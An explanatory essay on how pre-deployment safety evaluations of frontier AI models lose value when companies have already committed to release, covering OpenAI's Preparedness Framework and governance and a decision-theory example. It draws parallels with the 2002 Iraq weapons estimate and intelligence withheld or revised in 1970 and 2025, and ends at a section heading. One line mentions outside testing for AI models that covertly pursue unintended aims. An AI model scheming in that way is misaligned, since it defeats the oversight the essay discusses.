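# When safety assessments come after the decision to release an AI model

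## How a model is assessed and released, and why the order matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to them. Before releasing a model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They also test its behaviour and its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse or misbehaviour. These pre-deployment evaluations exist to inform the release decision, which is whether to offer the model to people outside the company and on what terms.

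By the time testers start work, a company may already have announced a launch date, promised the model to customers or watched a rival release something similar. Governments faced the same problem long before AI, when they asked intelligence agencies to assess a threat after setting their policy on it. The influence of an assessment this late depends largely on who makes the decision and how much they would lose by waiting.

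### From training to launch

A model first learns from very large amounts of text and other data, and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training software rewards the better attempts. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Testers often receive a checkpoint while training continues, so the version they test may differ from the one the company releases. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to act on the results, but later training may add abilities or change behaviour, and only tests on a nearly final model will detect that. Some testing therefore has to come late, even if the company has no launch date in mind.

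A developer's staff normally use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, when its own staff use the model, the company tests alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and closely monitors the model's behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

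OpenAI's internal tests for the most serious dangers follow its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy covering harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development as well.

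Every covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, staff can follow up with "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI aims to test a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better elicitation technique.

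Outside testers may examine the model at around the same time. Four organisations recur in the cases from 2024 to 2026:

- METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures what models can do autonomously. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies supply it with free access and usage.
- Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.
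- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models with a focus on national security.

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to involve such testers, and for how long. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, OpenAI says it "may" seek outside input. The access window, the time between a tester receiving a model and the deadline for findings, can be just days. METR also evaluates some models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with the Chinese model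 DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Such reports inform the public and perhaps the next release, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the model they cover.

Developers normally publish their own report on a model, the system card, at launch. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the day of the launch. Later variants may get a shorter report. The October 2026 entry for GPT-6.1 Terra on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, is an addendum to the Astra card. Outside scientists who read a system card on launch day can find errors in it, but by then the company has already decided to release the model.

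### Who recommends and who decides

A review takes place between the tests and the launch. At OpenAI, this is done by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel drawn from several parts of the company. The group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group considers a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard matched to each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. Under the framework, OpenAI expects the group to keep such proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

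The group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's phrase. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

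The case for this arrangement is that somebody has to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and a named executive is easier to hold to account than a committee. But the same executive is also responsible for revenue, the launch date and the company's standing against its rivals. Adverse findings from the advisory group are not binding, so the group has to persuade that executive or, failing that, the board. The framework also sets no minimum time between the group receiving its reports and the launch.

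OpenAI also undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. For deployment governance, the document refers back to the Preparedness Framework, which makes leadership responsible for accepting the remaining risk. How firm the rule is therefore depends on when leadership decides what risk it will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides standard risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, and judges the risk against them only after analysing it. If a company chose its criteria after seeing the results, shortly before a launch, it could pick ones that the model already met. OpenAI partly follows the standard order, since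 it fixes indicative test scores beforehand. However, its final judgement on a threshold is "holistic", which allows it to use good sense but also means that pressure could influence the decision.

This arrangement is changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework because developing and testing more capable models inside the company had itself become riskier. OpenAI went further in September, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put one assessment well before any launch date.

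Who gathers the evidence is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety. The dispute is not about the division between advice and decision.

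### What makes a launch hard to stop

A commitment here means any step that makes it harder to hold a model back. A public launch date is the clearest example, because marketing, staff plans and press briefings all depend on it. Customers may have signed contracts or built products around a model they expect to receive. Investors may have put in money because a release was promised, or may be about to buy shares. Public statements are also commitments, because an executive who has called a model safe, or a minister who has declared a position, has to retract that statement to act on a bad result.

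When a rival releases a model, a developer that waits loses customers, and it can also argue that the danger is already in the world. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a version of this argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it confirms the facts rigorously, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model in such circumstances, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The conditions are real constraints, but the company that wants to launch also judges whether it has met them.

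An assessment in these circumstances can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. A late assessment starts, or delivers its results, after the developer has committed to the release. For example, a team might run excellent tests for three months, even though the company announced the launch date in the first week. A short assessment gives testers too little time to find out what the model can do, which can happen even when the developer is free to postpone the release. A ratifying assessment is requested or rewritten to support a decision already made. It may be long and technically careful, because the problem is what the decision-maker wanted from it. A single release can have all three problems, but more testing time fixes only the second.

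### What a test is worth

A test can improve a release decision only if some possible result would change what the developer does. If the company will launch regardless of what the testers find, even a flawless test won't change that launch, though staff may learn from it for the next model. In decision theory, the value of information is the gain from being able to act on a finding. A small example, with illustrative numbers that describe no real model, shows how commitment reduces this value.

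Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 100 and releasing a dangerous one costs 600, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Without a test, release has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. Holding back earns nothing and costs C, which stands for broken contracts, lost ground and embarrassment. So the company releases. Now add a test that catches danger with probability d and raises no false alarms. With probability 0.1 × d the model is dangerous and the company finds out, in which case it can pay C instead of 600. The test is therefore worth

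0.1 × d × (600 − C)

as long as C is below 600. Once C reaches 600, holding back hurts at least as much as the release would, so the company has no reason to act on the alarm and the test is worth nothing.

| Cost of holding back (C) | Worth of a test that catches every danger (d = 1) | Worth of a test that catches half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect test at C = 300 is worth 30, the same as a test at C = 0 that misses half of all dangers. Rushed testing can therefore do as much damage as late testing. A short access window lowers d, but more days can raise it again. Commitment raises C, and at C = 600 no amount of extra testing helps. In a ratifying assessment, the testers may well detect the danger, but if the decision-maker's version of the report leaves it out, d is in effect zero.

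Real tests raise false alarms, which further reduce the value of a late test. If the test also flagged one safe model in ten, acting on its results would stop being worthwhile once C reached about 268, even with d = 1. Each false alarm loses C plus the 100 that a safe release would have brought.

The 600 counts harm to everyone, but a company bears only part of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Suppose its share is 200 and it pays all of C. The value to the company of acting on the test is then 0.1 × d × (200 − C), which falls to zero at C = 200. If C is again 300, acting on a perfect test is still worth 30 to society as a whole, but the company would be paying 300 to avoid a loss of 200, so on self-interest alone it would launch. If part of C is only revenue that moves to a rival, the cost to society of waiting is lower than 300, and the company's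 interest diverges further from everyone else's. Legal duties and promises that are expensive to break can narrow the gap.

A company can also respond to an alarm by adding a safeguard and releasing the model anyway. Suppose C has reached 600, but a filter costing 50 would prevent half the harm. Acting on an alarm then saves 300 − 50 = 250, and a perfect test is worth 25 even though cancelling the launch is no longer a realistic option. A company that bears only 200 of the harm would still gain by adding the filter, but its expected gain from the test would be only 5.

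## The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main public justification was that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Five months earlier, the US intelligence agencies had reached much the same conclusion in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their formal joint judgement. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active programmes.

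The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks, when Congress was about to vote on the use of force and President George W. Bush was, by several accounts, already set on war. It was therefore both a late assessment and a short one. People dispute whether it was also a ratifying assessment, written to support a decision already made, and the answer differs between the classified estimate and the public paper.

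### Who asked for the estimate, and when

Work on a public case against Iraq began months before anyone requested a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). On 8 May 2002, after a White House meeting, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, and an analyst produced an early draft within two weeks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives this chronology. The committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats all approved the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

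On 23 July the British prime minister, Tony Blair, met senior ministers and officials to discuss Iraq. The minutes, known as the Downing Street memo, leaked in 2005 and appear in full in PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005). Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported from recent talks in Washington that people there now saw military action as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, thought Bush had decided to act but not when. He also found the case thin, because Iraq's weapons capability was smaller than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran.

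The memo is good evidence of what British leaders believed but weaker evidence of what Bush had decided. Its famous sentence is an aide's summary of one man's impressions, and the defence secretary told the same meeting that the Americans had made no decisions.

The administration committed itself publicly a month later, when Vice President Dick Cheney said in a speech on 26 August that there was no doubt Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies had not written a comprehensive joint assessment of the subject since December 2000, and had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) to it.

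Congress asked for the estimate. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, on 9 September, and Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote a day later. Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin also sent letters within the week. In Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, a collection of interviews, Graham recalls that Tenet was reluctant and said his staff were overstretched. Even so, Tenet had ordered the work by the morning of 12 September. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 1 October. The House of Representatives authorised the use of force on 10 October, by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate followed the next day, by 77 to 23.

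The White House had not requested the estimate. Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer who coordinated assessments on the Middle East, said he received no request from any administration policymaker for an assessment on Iraq until a year into the war. *Pillar of Truth* (Cirincione, 2006) quotes this from an article Pillar published in Foreign Affairs after leaving government. Bush did receive intelligence by another route. When Senator Richard Lugar complained at a hearing that the president lacked an NIE, Tenet answered that he saw Bush six mornings a week.

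### Nineteen days

The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages NIEs, told the Senate committee's staff that an estimate typically takes three to six months, and that 60 days would be very fast. The Iraq estimate took 19 days. Guidelines from 1994 did allow a "fast track" of two to three weeks, and during the Suez crisis of 1956 officials drafted an estimate in about half an hour and cleared it within a few more hours. But the 1956 estimate dealt only with what the Soviet Union intended to do, while the 2002 estimate covered Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and the missiles and aircraft that might deliver the weapons.

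A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) normally starts with terms of reference, which set out the questions. Someone then writes a draft, experts in each agency comment on it, and the agencies' representatives meet, more than once if necessary, to agree on a text or record dissents. Other intelligence officers and a panel of outside experts usually review the agreed draft before the agency heads see it.

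In 2002 four national intelligence officers divided up the subjects and began by assembling text from existing papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September, held one all-day meeting on the 25th and sent out a second draft on the 26th. They skipped the peer review and the outside panel. The council's vice chairman defended this by saying that nobody held a different view, so outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus". The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with important parts of the draft, though he may have been right about the outsiders he had in mind.

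Several analysts pointed to mistakes that the pace had caused. The estimate's key judgements, the summary at the front, stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA biological weapons analyst said that "we assess" should have come before this statement, because the main text was more cautious. A CIA nuclear analyst regretted an unqualified sentence about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium. An INR analyst disagreed with the claim that Iraq was building drones probably meant to spread biological agents. He never added his agency's name to the Air Force's dissent, which he blamed on the speed of the process. An Energy Department analyst complained that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur".

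Most of the analysts nevertheless thought that more time would have improved the wording without changing the conclusions. The committee found that the deadline caused none of the estimate's fundamental flaws, but it faulted the agencies for not starting an estimate before senators demanded one. In his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), Tenet wrote that the work should have begun earlier and that he had been wrong to think an NIE unnecessary.

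These two findings are consistent if an early start helps with gathering and checking evidence as well as with drafting. The main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories was a defector code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service was questioning. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, told Frontline that Tenet asked him to look into Curveball in late September, when the estimate was finished or nearly finished. Another week of drafting could not have settled whether Curveball was reliable. Investigators would have needed access to him, and only one American intelligence official had met him before the war.

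### The aluminium tubes

The dispute that mattered most to the nuclear judgement was about aluminium tubes, and it was already 17 months old when the agencies met to prepare the estimate. In 2001 they had learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across. The tubes could have served as bodies for small artillery rockets or as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb.

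On 10 April 2001 CIA analysts wrote that the tubes had little use other than uranium enrichment. The next day the Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, published the opposite view. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990 and were better suited to conventional weapons. Within a month they had identified the probable use, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made from similar tubes. International inspectors had seen tens of thousands of those tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996. In August the department followed up with an eight-page technical paper, which noted that the tube walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors.

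CIA analysts wrote at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, without adding new support for their view. Most of these went only to senior policymakers, so analysts in other agencies could not read them. The CIA's main technical argument was that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The Senate committee found this false, since the tubes were more than twice as long as Zippe's and much thicker. Tenet testified that he did not learn of the disagreement until mid-September 2002. The committee concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's side.

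The CIA commissioned a second opinion from contractors. On 16 September they received a stack of material, all of it from the CIA. They did not consult the Energy Department, and the next day they delivered a paper supporting the CIA's view.

At the meeting on 25 September, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and INR thought they were probably for rockets. The estimate said that "most agencies" took the first view. The four agencies that weigh evidence from all sources were evenly split, so the majority depended on two others, which collect signals and satellite images. The estimate also relied on the Army's experts on ground weapons, who thought the tubes unsuitable for rockets. Those experts did not attend the meeting, and their Iraq analyst did not know of an Italian rocket that used the same alloy in the same dimensions.

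The committee later concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Haste can't be the main reason the estimate's majority got this wrong, because the agencies had had well over a year to compare their evidence and had mostly failed to address one another's arguments. The deadline only removed a last chance to do so. The estimate still included the dissenters' views, and John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, told Frontline that the Energy Department had three full pages in the classified text. Even if the department had clearly won the argument over the tubes, the agencies would not have unanimously reversed their judgement that Iraq's nuclear programme was restarting, because the department's own analysts believed this on other grounds, including Iraq's purchases of magnets. Only INR judged the evidence for a restart inadequate.

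### What the public read

On 4 October, three days after the agency heads approved the estimate, the CIA released an unclassified paper on the same subject. The paper, begun in May, had no proper summary, so staff took the new estimate's key judgements, removed the secret material and attached them to the older draft. Many expressions of doubt disappeared in the process.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
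|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, though "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
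| Drones | Probably for biological attack; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological attack |
| Biological attack on the US | Iraq might try if it feared for the regime's survival, or for revenge | Iraq could potentially strike the US homeland |

The judgement on biological weapons had already become firmer before this. According to the Senate committee, every earlier joint assessment had said that Iraq *could* have biological weapons. The classified estimate stated in its key judgements that Iraq *had* them, though its main chapters were more cautious. Readers of the public paper had no access to those chapters, so they could not tell how much was inference.

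The officials involved gave the committee mundane reasons for the changes. In May, the officer in charge of the paper, who held Pillar's post, had advised the analyst to avoid "we believe" and similar phrases because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. The council also had a policy of not revealing disagreements between agencies in public, because Iraq might pick up a plausible cover story for the tubes. The committee was not persuaded that the doubts had to be removed. A 1998 paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and still conveyed uncertainty with words such as "could" and "probably".

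So perhaps nobody gave instructions to make the threat look more certain, but the purpose of the public paper is clear. The White House had asked for it in May, when no vote was pending and no estimate existed. Pillar told Frontline that officials requested and published it to make a stronger case to the American public for war, and that he regretted his part in it. Of the two documents, the public paper fits the description of a ratifying assessment.

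### Pressure or prior belief

Pillar's broader charge, made in Foreign Affairs, was that the administration used intelligence "to justify a decision already made". He conceded that the weapons assessments were flawed, but argued that they did not lead to the war. The agencies thought Iraq was probably several years from a nuclear weapon and unlikely to use any weapons of mass destruction against the United States unless the regime was in mortal danger. The Sun Journal quotes him as saying that if the official analysis as a whole had any policy implication, "it was to avoid war".

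Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) mocks Pillar as an analyst aggrieved that nobody had asked his opinion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* contains a more useful objection. The reviewer accepts that Bush seems to have decided early, but asks why analysts with second thoughts about the weapons did not speak up. Some did, as the dispute over the tubes shows. But most had no second thoughts, and that is the stronger challenge to any claim that the White House dictated the estimate's conclusions.

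Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had himself argued for an invasion, wrote in "Spies, Lies, and Weapons" (The Atlantic, 2004) that the belief that Saddam was hiding weapons was older than the Bush administration and that foreign intelligence services shared it. He also accused the administration of distorting the intelligence in public. The record supports him on the age of the belief. The agencies raised their assessment of Iraq's biological programme in December 2000, based on Curveball's reports, while Bill Clinton was still president. Human intelligence collectors were also instructed to find out only where the weapons were and how many there were, which presupposed that they existed.

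The October 2002 estimate expressed more certainty than earlier assessments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says this shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had begun to exert undue influence. Two official inquiries looked for such influence and did not find it. The Senate committee repeatedly asked analysts whether anyone had pressed them to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, and none said yes. One man reported pressure at a hearing, but it concerned Cuba, and he had not changed his view. The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which Bush appointed in 2004, also "found no evidence of political pressure", as quoted in The New York Sun's *The Robb-Silberman Report*, and blamed poor analysis instead. But it added that analysts had worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism. The Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study*,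 also traced some of the estimate's weaknesses to how the agencies had produced it, including the very short schedule.

These findings are good evidence against the idea that officials dictated the text, but weaker evidence against what Pillar described to Frontline. He said that analysts knew a decision for war had been made, that most of the errors were in nuance and caveats, and that there were many small opportunities to shade the wording one way. He admitted that nobody could say how far this had affected any particular judgement. An analyst who had chosen the stronger word could still truthfully deny, when questioned, having been coerced.

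Pillar also suggested a motive unrelated to pleasing the White House. If American troops were about to enter Iraq, the worst mistake an analyst could make was to miss chemical weapons that might kill them, so the approaching war gave honest analysts a reason to err towards warning. This was a problem because readers were using the same estimate to decide whether to go to war.

Neither inquiry's main report covered how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Senate committee left that to a second phase, which it completed in June 2008. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee concluded that several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons had no support in the intelligence available at the time.

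### Would more time have changed the estimate?

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in "Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures" (2006). He found plenty of bad practice, including a failure to test alternative explanations, but thought careful analysts would still have judged, with less confidence, that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes. Saddam had built such weapons before, used some of them and lied to inspectors, so it seemed far-fetched that he had secretly disarmed and was still behaving as if he had something to hide.

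Events after October 2002 lend him some support, because the analysts in effect got more time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November. They visited a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as a site for producing biological agents, and found no sign of weapons work. Nuclear inspectors examined the tubes and found Iraq's rocket explanation entirely consistent with the evidence. CIA analysts responded that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. These months are an imperfect test, however, because the agencies had already endorsed a firm judgement and an invasion looked close, so the analysts had more to retract than they would have had in 2001.

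An estimate begun a year earlier would probably have reached the same conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, but with more hedging. The nuclear conclusion was easier to overturn. CIA analysts told the Senate committee that the tubes were the principal basis for their belief that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A proper technical review that brought together the Energy Department's engineers and the Army's rocket experts could have removed the nuclear conclusion from the estimate.

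### Would a different estimate have changed the decision?

The evidence suggests that the White House did not rely on the estimate. The administration did not ask for it, and officials had made their strongest claims before the agencies wrote it. They also went ahead despite hearing doubts. According to the Arms Control Association, INR's director, Carl Ford, told the Silberman-Robb commission that before the invasion he had told senior officials that Iraq might not have restarted its nuclear programme.

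Lower-level officials had also concluded that new information would not change the decision to go to war. In early February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell was about to present the case against Iraq to the United Nations. A man on loan to the CIA, the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball, read a draft of the speech and warned that Curveball might be unreliable. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied by e-mail that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Powell used Curveball's claims the next day. The deputy chief later told the Senate committee that he had based his view on newspaper reports, that nobody had pressured him, and that his superiors already knew of the concerns.

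Powell might have acted on the warning. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, told Frontline that Powell had cut a claim about a meeting between a hijacker and Iraqi agents, and had qualified the passage on the tubes after hearing that experts disagreed. Nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. Better assessment could have changed what the administration said in public, and perhaps how many people believed it, even if the decision to go to war was already fixed.

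Congress is the harder case, since its members had asked for the estimate and had not yet voted when it arrived. But they had only about ten days to study it, and few seem to have tried. McLaughlin had often heard that only about six members read the full text, though he could not confirm the number. The full text included the dissents, and Graham, who had read them, voted against the war. To defeat the resolution in the Senate, 28 of its 77 supporters would have had to switch sides, because Cheney would have broken a tie in its favor. A classified estimate that expressed more doubt would probably not have changed that many votes, since most senators did not read it. A public paper that included the doubts, published months before the vote, would have had a better chance.

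## Cambodia 1970 and the Venezuelan gang memo of 2025

Congress had the Iraq estimate before it voted. In April 1970, as President Richard Nixon prepared to send troops into Cambodia, CIA director Richard Helms had a draft paper that bore on the invasion and chose not to pass it on. In spring 2025 the White House had its analysts' findings about a Venezuelan gang, but the president contradicted them in a legal proclamation. After a newspaper pointed this out, a senior intelligence official asked the analysts to rewrite the assessment.

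### The paper Helms did not send

North Vietnam kept bases in Cambodia for its war in South Vietnam. After Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, lost power in March 1970, US policymakers decided to send in troops to destroy the bases. A US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later examined what intelligence the policymakers had received, and published its account in 1976 in the first book of its final report. The policymakers had an estimate from February, before Sihanouk's fall, and day-to-day reporting from the intelligence agencies. They never received a formal paper on Cambodia after Sihanouk or on what an invasion might achieve.

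Helms had wanted to give them something of the kind. Analysts in the CIA's Office of National Estimates were writing a long memorandum about Indochina, and on 7 April Helms returned an early draft with a note to Abbot Smith, who chaired the Board of National Estimates. The note asked for a good paper, "even if I have to make the controversial judgments myself", and added, "We owe it to the policymakers I feel."

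The next draft, dated 17 April and titled "Stocktaking in Indochina: Longer Term Prospects", dealt only briefly with a possible American attack. The analysts thought that losing the Cambodian bases would endanger North Vietnam's strategy, but that Cambodia could not drive the North Vietnamese out by itself. That would take "heavy and sustained bombing and large numbers of foot soldiers", which only the United States and South Vietnam could supply. Such an effort could seriously handicap the Communists and increase the war's toll on them, but it "probably would not prevent them from continuing the struggle in some form".

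The committee later said the draft memorandum argued that the operation would not stop North Vietnam's drive to control Indochina. That summary is blunter than the passage the committee printed, half of which a supporter of the invasion could have quoted. The draft was more useful as a guide to what an attack would require and how much to expect from it.

Helms received the draft 13 days before the planned invasion. On 29 April, the day before the invasion began, he decided not to send the draft to the White House. The date appears in a cable from Warner (1976), which gave Helms the committee's draft account of the affair. In a handwritten note, Helms told Smith they should look at the paper again on 1 June and "see if we would keep it or make certain revisions".

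It is less clear when Helms learned of the invasion. George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnamese affairs, testified that Helms was told in advance, on the strict condition that he not inform the analysts or even Smith, but the committee gives no date for this. The CIA did know by 21 April that Nixon was at least threatening the bases. In *Conveying the Word to Hanoi* (1970), a memorandum of that date to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the agency reported that it had spread a warning at the president's request. The warning was that American troops would strike the Communist forces' sanctuaries if those forces attacked the Cambodian capital. The threat did not mean that Nixon had decided to invade, but it made the draft's few lines on an attack more pertinent.

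### Why he held it back

The committee could not establish Helms's reasons, and Helms said his memory had become hazy. James Graham, a member of the Board of National Estimates, recalled that Helms would have thought it "most counterproductive" to send the White House such a negative assessment. Carver rejected that explanation. He thought Helms had worried that the paper would "look a little fatuous" because it assumed that the war would continue without any major new operation. Anyone who disliked its conclusions could have dismissed them by saying that the analysts didn't know what was about to happen. Carver was relying on his memory of several conversations and could not cite a particular one.

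Carver's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The draft did consider an American attack, and Helms had offered three weeks earlier to supply the difficult judgements himself. Since he knew about the operation, he could have added a page of his own for the few readers who also knew.

Helms also withheld a second paper from the White House, and Carver's explanation does not cover it. Six weeks later, while troops were still in Cambodia, the State Department asked for a special estimate of North Vietnam's intentions, including the effect of the invasion. The analysts, who by then knew about the operation, completed a heavily hedged draft just as it was ending. They warned that the data were incomplete, judged that the Communists' situation was "by no means critical" and advised "a good deal of caution" about any lasting effect. Helms may have thought the draft too provisional to be useful,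 but he could no longer object that the analysts were uninformed.

Helms had given way on an unwelcome judgement before. In September 1969 he deleted a paragraph from an estimate on Soviet forces after William Baroody, an assistant to the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told him that it contradicted Laird's public position. In the paragraph, the analysts had called it highly unlikely that Moscow would seek the ability to destroy America's forces in a first strike. The State Department's representative restored the paragraph as a footnote. Baroody remembered discussing the disagreement but was fairly confident that he had not pressed for a deletion.

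Helms still sent the White House some papers on the region. *Memorandum to Mr. Helms on SNIE 13-9-70* (Holdridge, 1970) shows that in June 1970 a member of Kissinger's staff drafted questions for Helms about a special estimate of how China might react to events in Indochina. So Kissinger was reading at least some of these estimates closely enough to ask about them.

In his 1976 telegram to the committee, Helms said that a director should make the estimates and ensure that they reach the president personally, but should also judge how much paper the president will tolerate. "One does not want to lose one's audience," he wrote. This is a reasonable argument for not sending the draft. On 29 April it had almost no chance of stopping the invasion, and sending it might have lost Helms some of the trust he needed for later papers. But Nixon still had to decide how long the troops would stay and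 what they should try to achieve, and the draft was relevant to both decisions. Helms had also had the draft for 12 days, and for most of that time it would have been less obviously too late to send it.

### An assessment and a proclamation

Tren de Aragua began around 2007 as a gang in a Venezuelan prison and spread to other countries as millions of Venezuelans emigrated. In early 2025 President Donald Trump's administration wanted to deport the gang's alleged members from the United States without the usual hearings. It turned to the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows the government to remove citizens of a country that has declared war on the United States or is invading it. On its face the law requires a link to a foreign state, so it mattered whether Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro, controlled the gang.

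The White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an assessment while preparing the proclamation. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the request came in February. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the think tank CSIS, dates it to late January and attributes it to Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff. According to CSIS, such an assessment normally takes about a month, so there is little sign that the council had to rush. It delivered its findings on 26 February, 16 days before Trump signed the proclamation.

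| Date in 2025 | Document | Position on Venezuela's role |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | First assessment | The government does not control the gang; the FBI partly dissents and sees some links |
| 14 March | Trump's proclamation | The gang wages irregular warfare on the United States, partly at the Maduro government's direction |
| 24 March | Joe Kent's email to the council | Flooding the country with migrants is a hostile act, even if the government does not direct the gang |
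| 7 April | Second assessment | The government probably has no policy of cooperating with the gang and is not directing its US operations; the FBI agrees but thinks some officials help its members migrate |

Judging by the dates alone, the first assessment therefore came early enough to inform the decision. The proclamation became public on 15 March, and the government flew several planeloads of people to a prison in El Salvador. The Times revealed the February findings on 20 March. The next day the Justice Department announced a criminal investigation into the leak and called the article inaccurate.

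### The request to rethink

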